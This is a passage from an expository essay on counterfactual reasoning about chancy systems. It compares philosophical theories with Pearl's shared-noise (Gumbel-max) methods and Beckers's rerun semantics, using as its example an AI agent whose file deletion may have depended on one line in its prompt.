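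The argument works for the agent with much smaller numbers. Suppose that any chance above 95% counts as very high, and imagine a hundred independent runs without the line. In each run the agent has a 97% chance of keeping the file, so it would keep the file in each, and by agglomeration in all hundred. But the chance of that is $0.97^{100}$, or just under 5%. The chance of at least one deletion is therefore above 95%, so the agent would delete the file at least once. A higher threshold only requires more runs. Anyone who keeps a threshold below certainty has to give up agglomeration, which is hard to accept, since agglomeration seems to be no more than putting together two things that would both happen.

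Hájek (2014) adds another objection in *Probabilities of counterfactuals and counterfactual probabilities*. A doctor tells your father, "If you were to take this pill, you would survive." He takes it and dies. On Leitgeb's condition, the doctor may still have told the truth if the chance of survival was very high. Hájek thinks you would have a much stronger lawsuit than if the doctor had said "you would very probably survive", which suggests that the two sentences differ in meaning. Suppose an evaluator promises an operator that the agent would keep the file if the line were absent. If the agent then deletes the file when the line is absent, the evaluator is in the doctor's position.

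Dorothy Edgington avoids these problems by denying that counterfactuals are true or false. She thinks we judge one by supposing the antecedent and asking how likely the consequent was. "Without the line, the agent would have deleted the file" then gets a value of 0.03. Hájek asks what this number is a probability of, since a probability is normally the probability that something is true. A bet that the agent would have kept the file would be worth nothing because no result could win it, even though that sentence has a value of 0.97 on Edgington's view.

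### Unsettled but not false

Kocurek defends the truth of "would" claims differently, by attacking the step from chance to falsehood. Hájek's argument for this step can be put as two principles. The first is that if B would have had some chance of happening, then B could have happened. The second is that "B would have happened" is incompatible with "B could have failed to happen". Together, the principles seem to imply that any chance of failure makes a "would" claim false.

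Kocurek compares counterfactuals to claims about the future. It sounds wrong to say "the coin will land heads, and there's a chance it won't". But we don't conclude from the chance of tails that "the coin will land heads" is false, and if the coin does land heads, whoever predicted it was right. Both halves of the odd-sounding sentence can be true, but they cannot both be settled, which for Kocurek means having a chance of 1. In the same way, a 3% chance of deletion shows that "the agent would have kept the file" is not settled, but it doesn't show that the sentence is false.

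How confident we should be in counterfactuals supports Kocurek. If a fair coin is never tossed, you should be almost certain that it would have landed heads at least once in a billion tosses, but you should have no confidence that it would have had a 100% chance of doing so, because there would have been a tiny chance of a billion tails. If "would" meant "would with a chance of 1", as in the version of Hájek's position that Kocurek considers most defensible, you should be equally confident of both.

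In Kocurek's own theory, as in Stalnaker's, each world has a single closest world where the antecedent is true. The chance of a counterfactual is the total chance of the worlds from which it is true. This gives the result that

$$\mathrm{Ch}(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} B) = x \quad \text{if and only if} \quad A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \mathrm{Ch}(B) = x.$$

This equivalence may be why people easily confuse the two readings of "there is a 3% chance that it would have deleted the file anyway".

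Lewis could still ask what makes one world without the line the closest. If some real fact does, Kocurek has brought back the hidden feature. If nothing does, the choice is arbitrary, and we are back with Stalnaker's indeterminacy. Hájek also points out that a prediction about a coin is eventually tested, whereas a claim about an untossed coin never is. Kocurek accepts this difference but doubts that it makes the claim about the untossed coin false. The comparison with the future is a good reason not to call "would" claims false, but a weaker reason to call any particular claim true.

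### Morgenbesser's coin

The rivals so far have mostly considered what was likely beforehand. An example from Sidney Morgenbesser suggests that what actually happened afterwards matters too. In Phillips's (2007) version, from *Morgenbesser cases and closet determinism*, a gambler calls heads while a genuinely chancy coin is in the air, and it lands tails. The call has no effect on the coin. The gambler seems right to say, "If I had bet tails, I would have won."

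Jonathan Schaffer presented the gambler case in 2004 as a counterexample to Lewis's theory. On Lewis's standard account, it is false that the gambler would have won by betting tails, because in some of the closest worlds where the gambler bets tails, the coin lands heads. The bombs on Flights 13 and 17 raised the same issue.

The example suggests a rule. When we imagine that the antecedent is true, we should hold fixed any chance outcomes that do not causally depend on it. Edgington builds a rule of this kind into her account by using the chance

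$$\mathrm{Ch}_t(C \mid A \ \text{and}\ E),$$

where $t$ is a time when A could still have come about, and $E$ covers the later facts that are causally independent of A but affect whether C happens. Given only a bet on tails, the gambler's chance of winning is 0.5. Given also that the coin lands tails, it is 1.

The rule does not need a hidden feature, since anyone can see how the coin landed. It also avoids the problem that led Lewis to exclude later history, which was that carrying over too many later facts makes causes disappear. If the line caused the deletion, the missing file and the operator's complaint do not carry over to the situation without the line, because both depend on the deletion.

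Edgington supports the rule with a lottery whose draw is a matter of chance. You watch your rival win on television. If we may not hold the result fixed, it seems that your rival would very probably have lost had you scratched your nose a minute earlier.

Phillips accepts this conclusion. He thinks the claim about your nose is true but useless, and that it sounds absurd because we keep assuming determinism. He describes a poker player who folds a three and a five of clubs and then sees the ace, two and four of clubs dealt. If the cards came from a shuffled deck, the player is right to think "if I had stayed in, I would have won", because the order of the deck was already fixed. But if a genuinely random device generates the cards after the betting, at a time that does not depend on whether anyone bets, Phillips thinks the same thought is wrong. All the causes of the cards would have been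 the same if the player had stayed in, but in a chancy world those causes fix only the probabilities.

Phillips is right that the causes do not guarantee the cards. But Edgington can hold the cards fixed without claiming that the causes guarantee them. Many people will also find the claim about the nose harder to accept than her rule.

The wording of the rule is a more serious problem. Hájek imagines that Edgington misses a plane, which then crashes because it is overloaded with passengers. If she had caught it, it would have been even heavier, so surely it would still have crashed. But the crash is not causally independent of whether she boards, so her rule does not hold it fixed. Lewis would also object that the rule uses causal dependence to decide which counterfactuals are true, because he wanted to use counterfactuals to explain causal dependence.

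In the agent's case, the rule does not carry over the deletion, because the prompt affected it. The rule might carry over the sampler's random number, if the prompt did not influence that number. A recorded seed would then be like a coin that has already landed, and there could be a settled answer about the file without any hidden feature.

The table shows what each view implies if the agent's choice was a matter of genuine chance.

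| View | "Without the line, it would have deleted the file" | "Without the line, it would have kept the file" |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis | False | False |
| Lewis's objector | True or false, but nobody can tell which | True or false, but nobody can tell which |
| Stalnaker | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Hájek | False | False |
| Williams | False | False, unless a 3% outcome is atypical |
| Leitgeb | False | True if 0.97 counts as very high |
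| Edgington | Only a probability, 0.03 | Only a probability, 0.97 |
| Kocurek | Unsettled, with a chance of 0.03 | Unsettled, with a chance of 0.97 |
| Holding independent outcomes fixed | True or false if the random number carries over; otherwise only a probability | True or false if the random number carries over; otherwise only a probability |

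## Holding the sampling noise fixed: the case for settled outcomes

If we know the random values a sampler used, we can work out which token it would have produced with different probabilities. For the agent, this means removing the line from the prompt, recomputing the probabilities, and reusing the original random values to pick between "delete" and "keep". The result is a definite yes or no instead of a probability of 3%. Researchers have applied this shared-noise method to language models since 2024. It comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of counterfactuals, which does not rank possible worlds.

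### Pearl's three steps

Pearl describes a system with a structural causal model, which has an equation for each variable that gives its value from the values of its causes. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*, separate the variables that people can observe, $V$, from the unobserved disturbances, $U$. Each observable variable is a deterministic function of the others and the disturbances:

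$$V_i = f_i(V_1, \dots, V_n, U_1, \dots, U_m)$$

A probability distribution over the disturbances contains all the randomness in the model. Once they have definite values, so does everything else.

Balke and Pearl's example is a firing squad. Bob, one of the riflemen, normally fires only if the captain signals for an execution, and the prisoner normally dies only if someone shoots. Suppose the captain signals for the prisoner's release, but the prisoner dies. Perhaps Bob had an itchy trigger finger, or perhaps the prisoner died of fright. If Bob had not fired, the prisoner would have lived in the first case but still died in the second. So our confidence that the prisoner would have lived should depend on how likely each explanation is, given what happened.

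The calculation has three steps:

1. Abduction: use what happened to update the probabilities of the disturbances.
2. Action: replace the equation for the variable that is supposed to be different with its new value, and leave the other equations alone.
3. Prediction: work out the outcome from the changed equations and the updated disturbances.

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes the third step as running the changed model with the updated noise as its random seed. It also points out that the three steps define what a counterfactual is in such a model, so there is no separate fact to check their result against.

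The second step rules out backtracking, as Lewis's standard reading does. Supposing that Bob did not fire does not change what the captain signalled, because Bob's equation no longer includes the captain's signal. But as *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2026) explains, Pearl explicitly changes a mechanism, whereas Lewis looks for the closest world.

Pearl and Lewis differ more over chance. In Pearl's models the noise has a definite value on every occasion, and this value carries over to the imagined situation, so it does what Lewis's hidden feature would have to do. Lewis would say that no such value exists for a radioactive atom, but a language model's random values were generated by a computer, which could have saved them.

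Running the agent again without the line skips the first step, because the sampler uses new noise. Pearl calls such a rerun an intervention and reserves the word "counterfactual" for calculations that keep what we learned about the noise from the original run.

### Why two chances are not enough

Suppose investigators know the agent's chances of deleting the file with and without the line, but nobody saved the sampling noise. If the noise settles both outcomes on every occasion, how likely is it that the agent would have deleted the file even without the line?

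When the two chances are closer together, say 0.6 with the line and 0.5 without it, the agent would delete the file on about 600 of a thousand occasions with the line and on about 500 without it. These two groups must share at least 100 occasions, since there are only a thousand in total, and they can share at most 500. So between 100 and 500 of the 600 deletions with the line would also have happened without it.

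In general, if the chance of an outcome is $p$ with the cause and $q$ without it, then

$$\max\!\left(0, \frac{p+q-1}{p}\right) \;\le\; P(\text{would have happened anyway} \mid \text{happened}) \;\le\; \min\!\left(1, \frac{q}{p}\right).$$

| Chance with the line | Chance without it | Lowest probability of deletion anyway | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.03 | 0 | 3.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

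Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, state these limits in terms of the probability of necessity, the probability that an outcome which followed a cause would not have occurred without it. This is one minus the probability in the table. They show that narrowing the limits requires further assumptions. The limits already assume that the cause is not more common on occasions when the system would have responded differently. Evaluators can ensure this by randomizing which runs include the line.

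In the original case, the probability of necessity is therefore at least 96.6%. The 97% that Lewis's objector gave follows if the outcomes with and without the line are independent, but with these numbers that assumption hardly matters. Anyone who accepts that there is a settled answer can be confident that the line was necessary for the deletion.

With chances of 0.6 and 0.5, the line was probably necessary under some assumptions about how the outcomes in the two conditions are paired, and probably unnecessary under others. A rule for pairing the outcomes is called a coupling. More runs with fresh noise would not provide one, because they only measure the two chances more precisely.

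The simple sampler that lays the probabilities along a line from 0 to 1 can produce either extreme, depending on where it places "delete". If "delete" always comes first, the agent deletes the file for any random number below 0.6 with the line in the prompt and below 0.5 without it, so five-sixths of the actual deletions would have happened anyway. But suppose "delete" comes first when the prompt contains the line and last when it doesn't. Without the line, the agent then deletes the file for numbers above 0.5. Only numbers between 0.5 and 0.6 lead to deletion in both cases, so one-sixth of the actual deletions would have happened anyway. Both versions give the same chances. Real samplers that start from the same seed can also give different outcomes for reasons of this kind.

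The common assumption of monotonicity, that a cause which raises the chance of an outcome never prevents it, rules out every coupling except the first. Here it would mean that the line never makes the agent keep a file it would otherwise have deleted. The probability that the agent would have deleted the file anyway is then exactly $q/p$. Even without this assumption, a cause that more than doubles the chance of an outcome has a probability of necessity above one half. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a doubling of risk as a test of legal responsibility, and they consider it a conservative reading of "more probable than not".

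Monotonicity applies only to two outcomes, whereas a sampler chooses among thousands of tokens. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, met the same difficulty in medicine. They wanted to find individual patients who would have fared differently if an algorithm had chosen their treatment, and they tested their method on simulated cases of sepsis. To show what can go wrong, they describe a change that affects the chances of four outcomes:

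| Outcome | Chance before the change | Chance after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the simple sampler orders the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4, then outcome 3 would have occurred after the change. If it puts 4 before 3, outcome 4 would have occurred. The first answer is strange, because the change made outcome 3 less likely and left outcome 2 as likely as before. We can't learn which order is right from any amount of data on how often each outcome occurs.

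Researchers can also calculate bounds for several outcomes, but *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reports that these are often very wide and sometimes run from 0 to 1. Most researchers therefore assume a particular causal model, often Oberst and Sontag's.

### The Gumbel-max sampler

Gumbel-max sampling gives each token its own random value. The sampler adds this value to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total:

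$$T_i = \arg\max_{t} \,\{\log D_{i,t} + U_{i,t}\}$$

Here $D_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ at position $i$. Each noise value $U_{i,t}$ is drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $x$ is $e^{-e^{-x}}$. With this noise, the probability of selecting token $t$ at position $i$ is exactly $D_{i,t}$.

Suppose the noise was 1.2 for "delete" and 0.4 for "keep" on the day the agent deleted the file.

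| Prompt | Token | Log probability | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the line | delete | −0.13 | 1.2 | 1.07 |
| With the line | keep | −2.12 | 0.4 | −1.72 |
| Without the line | delete | −3.51 | 1.2 | −2.31 |
| Without the line | keep | −0.03 | 0.4 | 0.37 |

The agent chooses "delete" with the line and "keep" without it, so on this method it would have kept the file. It would still have deleted the file only if the noise for "delete" had exceeded the noise for "keep" by about 3.5 or more.

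Oberst and Sontag chose this sampler for a property they call counterfactual stability. If token $t$ was sampled originally, a different token $s$ can be sampled after the change only if the change multiplied the probability of $s$ by a larger factor than it multiplied the probability of $t$. In their four-outcome example, outcome 2 could change to outcome 4, whose chance rose from 0.2 to 0.5, but not to outcome 3.

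When there are only two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity. The Gumbel-max sampler therefore always gives the highest possible probability that the original outcome would have happened anyway. This probability is 3.4% if removing the line lowers the outcome's chance from 0.88 to 0.03, and 83.3% if it lowers the chance from 0.6 to 0.5. Using the sampler to test whether the line was necessary therefore means using the coupling least favourable to concluding that it was.

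This holds for a choice between two tokens but not for a whole run. If the agent writes a plan before it acts, the changed prompt may alter the plan, and the sampler then applies the noise for later positions to different contexts. The line could prevent a deletion on some of these occasions. The limits from $p$ and $q$ still apply to the whole run, but the answer can fall anywhere between them.

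### Captain Lyra and Captain Maeve

Chatzi and colleagues built this sampler into two small models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. Saving a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every position would take a lot of memory, so their software instead saves the state of the random number generator at each position. To generate what would have followed if one word had been different, it copies the text before that word and inserts the replacement. At each later position, it restores the saved state, regenerates the same noise and adds it to the new log probabilities.

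In one test, Llama wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a legendary island, watches its treasure vanish and is left with her regrets. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. The story diverged after a few tokens with fresh sampling noise, but with the original noise it stayed almost the same until the captain reached the island, where Maeve wished for her lost love to return and he did. When the researchers instead deleted the word "trusty" from the description of the ship, only the last few words changed.

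If we had used fresh noise, we couldn't tell whether the new name had anything to do with the happy ending, since a second story about Lyra might have ended happily too. Reusing the original noise made the name the only thing that changed. But this does not show that the model associates the name Maeve with happy endings. The new name may have changed one close choice between two words, which then led to the rest of the story.

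Chatzi and colleagues also tested the method on answers to 2,000 questions from real users. They replaced one token in each answer, once in the first half and once in the second, and regenerated what followed. They compared the new text with the original using edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one text into another, adjusted for length. For both models, continuations with the original noise were closer to the original answers than continuations with fresh noise. The simple sampler, which lacks counterfactual stability, showed the same effect, but its continuations were further from the original answers than the Gumbel-max sampler's. How much of the original text survives therefore depends partly on which sampler the researchers choose.

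Their last experiment tested for bias. The models generated fictional census records, and the researchers changed each person's sex or race and regenerated the rest of the record with the original noise. In Llama's records, income stayed the same or fell for most men changed to women, and stayed the same or rose for most women changed to men. The original records did not show this pattern, since the median income was the same for both sexes. In Ministral's records, changing Asian American people to Black shifted their occupations from science and engineering towards the humanities.

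Fresh noise could also have revealed these average effects, given enough runs, because averaging the shared-noise results over all the noise that could have occurred gives the ordinary chances. Sharing noise lets us compare each fictional person with a counterpart generated with the same noise, so chance differences between people do not obscure the effect. Evaluators can compare two models in the same way. For these purposes, sharing noise reduces the number of samples needed, and nobody has to believe in settled counterfactuals to use it.

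### When nobody saved the noise

Most software does not save the noise, so Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, infer it from the text. They know which token won at each position and what score the network gave to every token. From this they draw noise values at random that are consistent with the result:

1. Draw the winning token's total from a Gumbel distribution, shifted according to the scores of the whole vocabulary.
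2. Draw a total for every other token, allowing only values below the winner's.
3. Subtract each token's score from its total, which leaves the noise.

Many different sets of noise values could have produced the same text, so repeating the procedure can give different answers. If an investigator repeatedly drew noise consistent with the agent's deletion and then removed the line, "delete" would be chosen again in about 3.4% of draws. That figure reflects the investigator's uncertainty about which noise occurred, much like the objector's 97% in a case of counterfeit chance. If someone had saved the noise, the investigator could find out whether the agent would still have chosen "delete" without the line.

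Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to look for side effects of modifying a model. They used MEMIT, a technique that edits facts stored in a model's weights, to make GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome and, in a separate edit, koalas in New Zealand. They also tested steering, which shifts the network's internal activity towards a trait such as honesty, and instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of following instructions.

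The original models continued 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences for up to 25 tokens. The researchers then inferred the sampling noise and used it to produce the sentences that the modified models would have written. Few of these sentences concerned the Louvre or koalas, so a perfectly targeted edit should have left nearly all of them unchanged. MEMIT came closest, with an edit distance of 10–15%. The other techniques changed more, and instruction tuning, for example, turned an Egyptian weightlifter into a squash player.

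They also examined 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. With the same sampling noise, the edited model placed it in Rome in 54.6% of them and kept it in Paris in the rest. Unrelated details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founding date moved from 1308 to 1108, and its founder became a Pope Hadrian.

A comparison of two fresh samples could not have shown this, because even an unmodified model rarely writes the same sentence twice. With the noise fixed, a modification that had no effect would leave every sentence unchanged. The size of the edit distance is harder to interpret. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, small differences in token choice build up quickly, so a large distance may come from one slight change near the start.

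Their results also depend on assuming that the original sampler was Gumbel-max. They defend this assumption with a theorem from the study of human choice. If a sampler adds independent noise from the same distribution to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, it can match the softmax probabilities for more than two tokens only if the noise is Gumbel. But a sampler need not add noise to scores, and the simple sampler doesn't. Chatzi and colleagues installed a Gumbel-max sampler before generating any text, so their results describe what that sampler would have done. If someone assumes a Gumbel-max sampler afterwards for text that a different sampler produced, the results no longer describe what the actual system would have done.

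### Hiding from a bear, facing a lion

Even with the right sampler, the same token can mean different things in different contexts. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, imagine an agent in a text adventure that sees a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion instead, option 2 would have been to face the animal. The original noise favours the token "2" because that token was sampled, so reusing the noise makes the agent more likely to face the lion. Pona and colleagues think that hiding from the bear is a reason to expect caution instead.

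They therefore apply Pearl's steps to a description of what the agent did, such as "cautious" or "courageous", instead of to the tokens. First they infer the noise behind the description, then work out which description would probably have applied in the new situation, and finally choose an action that fits it. This requires only samples from the model, not its scores. The descriptions can come from people or another language model.

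They compared the two methods on short biographies and Reddit comments. For the biographies, they steered a model from male towards female subjects. For the comments, they changed one token in the prompt. The table shows how often the most probable profession or emotion differed from the original.

| What should stay the same | Model | Sharing token noise | Abstract method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | GPT2-XL | 40% | 4% |
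| Emotion | GPT2-XL | 32% | 2% |
| Emotion | Llama 3.2 1B | 37% | 5% |

The abstract method preserved these descriptions better, as it was designed to, but preserving them may not always be desirable. If steering a model towards female subjects really does turn surgeons into nurses, an evaluator looking for bias needs to know, and a method that holds the profession steady would hide the change. Chatzi and colleagues treated this kind of change in occupation as their evidence.

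The bear and lion example still shows a real weakness in sharing token noise. Suppose the agent chooses from a numbered menu, and removing the line also reverses the order of the options. The same noise would still favour "1", which would now mean "keep" instead of "delete". The calculation would correctly give what this sampler would have picked with this noise, but the answer would depend on the menu's numbering. The abstract method avoids this problem by no longer following the sampler and instead estimating what an agent that behaved this way would probably do elsewhere. That is closer to predicting from character than to reconstructing the run.

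### Noise in a student's essay

The method can be useful even when no sampling noise was involved. McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (*Gumbel Machine*, 2026) wanted to show students a better version of their own work that still resembled the original. They treat a student's essay as if a language model had written it, infer the noise that would have produced it, and reuse that noise when the model writes a version with a higher or lower score. A setting called $\beta$ multiplies the noise, and higher values keep the new version closer to the student's.

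On summaries by school students, their trained model's output had a similarity to the original of 0.391 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.324 for the same model without the inferred noise. Agreement with the intended scores fell slightly, from 0.688 to 0.668. On longer essays by university students, similarity rose from 0.224 to 0.477, but agreement fell from 0.608 to 0.404. Four experienced teachers compared the new summaries with ones from a model that was simply told to make minimal edits. Excluding ties, they judged the Gumbel Machine's version more similar to the original 62% of the time, but did not find it significantly more useful overall.

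A student plans, revises and returns to earlier paragraphs, and doesn't choose words using Gumbel noise, so McNichols and colleagues describe their results as counterfactuals about a stand-in model, not about the student. They also set $\beta$ to 0.1 and 0.05, whereas Pearl's procedure would use the inferred noise at full strength. The study shows that inferred noise can carry over features of a text, but this is no evidence that there was a settled fact about what the text would otherwise have been.

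### Separating the change from luck

The best argument for sharing noise is that it separates the effect of a change from luck. Suppose an engineer removes the line from the prompt and runs the agent again, and this time it keeps the file. Both the prompt and the noise changed, so either could explain the result. If the engineer reuses the noise, only the prompt changes. The engineer can also put the line back and check that the agent deletes the file again.

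Averaging over many fresh runs would remove the sampling noise, but it would show only how the line affects the chance of deletion. An investigator asking about the day the file disappeared wants to know about one run, with the sampling noise it actually had. Those who prefer to run the model again, such as Sander Beckers, have to reply that this question has no answer beyond the line's effect on that chance.

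That reply does not follow from Lewis's argument when the noise was already there. Saved noise is an unmysterious example of the kind of hidden feature that Lewis could not find for genuinely chancy events. If the computer generated the noise before anyone wrote the prompt, it belongs to earlier history, which Lewis's own ranking holds fixed. If the computer generated it during the run, from a source the prompt could not affect, Edgington's rule about independent outcomes holds it fixed.

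However, the prompt can affect which noise applies to which choice. Suppose that without the line the agent begins its reply with one extra word but otherwise follows the same plan. The noise that led to "delete" may then apply to the word before it, and the decision about the file depends on noise that originally played no part in it. The outcome is still settled, and removing the line still made the difference, but only by shifting the noise by one word relative to the plan.

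An agent's environment also has noise, such as network delays or other people's changes to the same files. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) extends Gumbel-max sampling to an agent together with its environment, to work out what would have happened if the user had worded a request differently. An investigator who has saved only the sampler's noise can work out what the agent would have done up to the point where it first needed a response from the environment that the original run did not record.

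## Running the model again: the case for chances only

The shared-noise method takes from Pearl the assumption that the noise settles every outcome, even under alternatives that never happened. The statistician Philip Dawid criticized this assumption in *Causal inference without counterfactuals* (2000). He argued that nobody can observe how a patient would have fared under a treatment the patient did not receive, and that researchers cannot test their assumptions about such outcomes, even though their conclusions may depend on them.

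Dawid also thought that the assumption amounts to determinism. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Sander Beckers (2025) traces the dispute to the extra variable that Pearl adds to a chancy model to make it deterministic. Pearl once wrote that this variable could stand for a person's name or for the characteristics that determine how the person responds. Dawid and Vanessa Didelez replied that these are very different, because a name is only a label, while saying that people have characteristics that would let us predict their responses without error is a large claim about the world. They saw no good reason to base a general theory of causation on that claim.

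This is close to Lewis's complaint about the hidden feature, but Dawid goes further. He considers counterfactuals meaningless where no real characteristics fix the response, and he thinks researchers can study causes without them. Lewis keeps the counterfactual, but as a claim about what the chance of a response would have been.

### Complete models that are still chancy

Beckers proposes a compromise. He agrees with Dawid that we should not invent variables to make a model deterministic, and with Pearl that there is a general theory of counterfactuals. His theory covers causal models that meet two conditions. Every variable must represent something real, and the model must be complete, which means that no cause outside it would give us more information about the outcomes. Pearl assumes that we can always extend such a model until it is deterministic, but Beckers allows that even a full list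 of causes may give only a probability for an outcome.

He argues that this can happen even if the world is deterministic underneath. Suppose a machine has six internal states, each of which makes it print a different number. A coarser description records only whether the machine is in state six. If it isn't, five numbers are possible. We might add a variable that records which of the five states it is in, but Beckers requires every combination of values to describe a real possibility. The new variable would therefore also need several values when the machine is in state six, and if state six has no finer detail, those values would have nothing to represent.

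The argument shows that a chancy description can be legitimate, but not that the number the machine would have printed was unsettled, because someone who knows the internal state can ignore the coarse description. Beckers considers answering counterfactuals at the finer level and gives several reasons for not relying on it. We don't know that the world is fundamentally deterministic. Many of the causes people talk about, such as inflation or civil war, have no agreed translation into finer terms. And a coarse change can usually happen in many finer ways, with no basis for assigning each a probability.

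These reasons are weaker for a language model, because engineers built the sampler and know exactly how it turns a random number into a token. Beckers therefore needs the separate argument he gives for leaving the sampler out.

### Updating only what happened

The rule itself comes from Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*. A model of this kind gives, for each variable, the probabilities of its values under every possible setting of its inputs. Suppose a variable actually had inputs $i$ and took the value $v$. The updated probabilities are

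$$P_{\text{updated}}(v' \mid i') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i' = i \text{ and } v' = v \\ 0 & \text{if } i' = i \text{ and } v' \neq v \\ P(v' \mid i') & \text{if } i' \neq i \end{cases}$$

We update every variable this way, make the supposed change, and calculate the outcome from the updated probabilities. What happened is therefore evidence only about how each mechanism behaved with its actual inputs, whereas in Pearl's method it is also evidence about how the mechanism would have behaved with other inputs.

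The model has two variables, whether the prompt contains the line and whether the agent deletes the file. Let $p$ be the chance of deletion with the line and $q$ the chance without it. In the actual case, the line was there and the agent deleted the file. Updating on this raises the chance of deletion with the line from $p$ to 1 and leaves the chance without it at $q$. The probability that the file would have survived without the line is therefore $1-q$, or 97%, whereas Pearl's method without further assumptions gives a range.

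Beckers derives the same number in a second way, which shows what the rule assumes. The derivation gives the agent two potential outcomes on each occasion, one with the line and one without, and treats them as independent. With chances of 0.88 and 0.03, the occasions divide as follows.

| | Would delete without the line | Would keep without the line |
|---|---|---|
| Would delete with the line | 2.64% | 85.36% |
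| Would keep with the line | 0.36% | 11.64% |

Deletion with the line takes up 88% of occasions. Of these, 2.64 in 88, or exactly 3%, would have ended in deletion anyway.

Other researchers have made the same assumption. According to Beckers, Dawid briefly suggested it in 2000, and James Robins and Sander Greenland made it in a reply defending counterfactuals against Dawid. Galhotra and Halpern arrived at it independently in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024), and Beckers proves that their theory and his give the same answers here.

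Galhotra and Halpern also explain when the assumption fails. If a factor outside the model affects the outcome under both conditions, the two potential outcomes are not independent. Suppose the disk is full on half of all days, and the agent's chances of deletion are these:

| | With the line | Without the line |
|---|---|---|
| Disk full | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Disk not full | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 |

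The deletion raises the probability that the disk was full from 50% to 75%. The probability of deletion without the line is therefore $0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2$, or 65%. An investigator who knew only the averages would put it at 50%. The investigator has to account for the state of the disk, and a rerun has to start with the disk as it was that day.

### Why a language model needs only a rerun

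Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, applies the rule to chatbots and proves that it reduces to something very simple. The proof has three steps:

1. The inputs to each token are all the tokens before it, including the whole prompt.
2. If the prompt had been different, every token in the response would therefore have had different inputs from its actual ones.
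3. The rule updates probabilities only for the actual inputs, so none of the updates applies.

Let $x$ be the actual prompt, $y$ the actual output and $x^*$ a different prompt. Then the probability that the output would have been $y^*$ is

$$P^*(y^* \mid x, y, x^*) = P(y^* \mid x^*).$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary probability that the model gives this output in response to the other prompt. Beckers calls this result the simple semantics. We find out what the agent might have done without the line by removing it and running the agent again, enough times to estimate the chances well.

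This method needs no access to the sampler, the noise or even the network's scores, so it works for commercial models that people can only send prompts to. It can still require too many runs. If the model writes essays, for example, there are far too many possible outputs for anyone to estimate the probability of each. Beckers thinks the method is practical when there are few possible answers, as with yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, and whether a file survives is a yes-or-no question.

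The first step of the proof does not hold for every AI system. Suppose a planning model reads the prompt and passes a short plan to a second model, which sees only the plan. The plan was "clear old files", which gave the second model an even chance of deleting the file, and it did delete it. Without the line in the prompt, the planner would have had a 20% chance of writing the same plan, and any other plan would have left the file alone. Running both models again therefore gives a 10% chance of deletion. Beckers's own rule gives 20%, because it keeps the second model's actual output whenever that model receives its actual input. Beckers notes that the simple semantics fails for systems in which each step depends only on the current state. An agent that replaces its earlier context with a summary can be such a system.

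The rule also holds fixed the outcome of any chance event whose inputs the change does not affect. Morgenbesser's coin toss is an example, since the gambler's bet is not an input to it. Here Beckers sides with Edgington against Lewis's standard account.

If we also put the sampling noise into the model as a variable, the prompt is not one of the noise's inputs, so the rule holds the noise fixed and gives the same answer as Pearl's method. The rule therefore favours running the model again only if we leave the noise out, and Beckers has to explain why we should.

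### What counts as the model

Beckers distinguishes two ways to describe a language model. The literal description includes the pseudo-random generator and whatever sets its seed. The idealized description treats each token as a random draw from the probabilities that the network computes, and leaves out how a computer imitates the draw. Beckers accepts that, given the literal description and the noise from a given run, a counterfactual question has a definite yes-or-no answer. But he thinks the idealized description is the intended one.

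His argument uses a sampler that takes its seed from the time of day. Someone runs the model on a Tuesday and asks what it would most likely have answered to a different prompt. On the literal reading, the answer may change completely if we also suppose it was Wednesday. Nobody who asks how a language model would have responded has the day of the week in mind. Computer scientists face the same problem with programs that use random numbers. They usually define the meaning of such a program by its probabilities, so two programs with different generators can count as the same.

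This shows that adding a condition can change the literal answer, but the answer can still be true without that condition. The same is true of many counterfactuals, such as the one about the soaked match. If nobody supposes that it was Wednesday, the closest worlds are ones where it was Tuesday and the seed is the one the computer actually used.

Beckers's argument works better as an account of which question people are asking. A developer who replaces one correct sampler with another has not changed the model in any way that users care about, so an answer about what *the model* would have done should not depend on the sampler. An investigator may instead ask what *this computer* would have done on the day the file disappeared, and that question includes the sampler. Beckers doubts that anyone can answer it in practice, because a language model keeps no record of its past computations. But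 the work of Chatzi and colleagues shows that the software around the model can keep one.

He also criticizes their method for using neither description. It includes the sampler in the causal model, as the literal description does, but assumes that replacing the sampler leaves the language model the same. In his view, Gumbel-max sampling adds a preference for outputs close to the original rather than revealing what would have happened.

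Beckers shows how to add such a preference without any noise. We list the outcomes that counterfactual stability allows, discard the rest, and rescale the model's probabilities for the alternative prompt so that they add up to one. The results can differ from those of Gumbel-max sampling. In one of his examples, the actual outcome has no chance under the alternative, and the other two have chances of 0.4 and 0.6. Stability allows both, so their probabilities stay the same. Gumbel-max sampling gives 0.35 and 0.65, and Beckers finds nothing in the observation to justify the shift.

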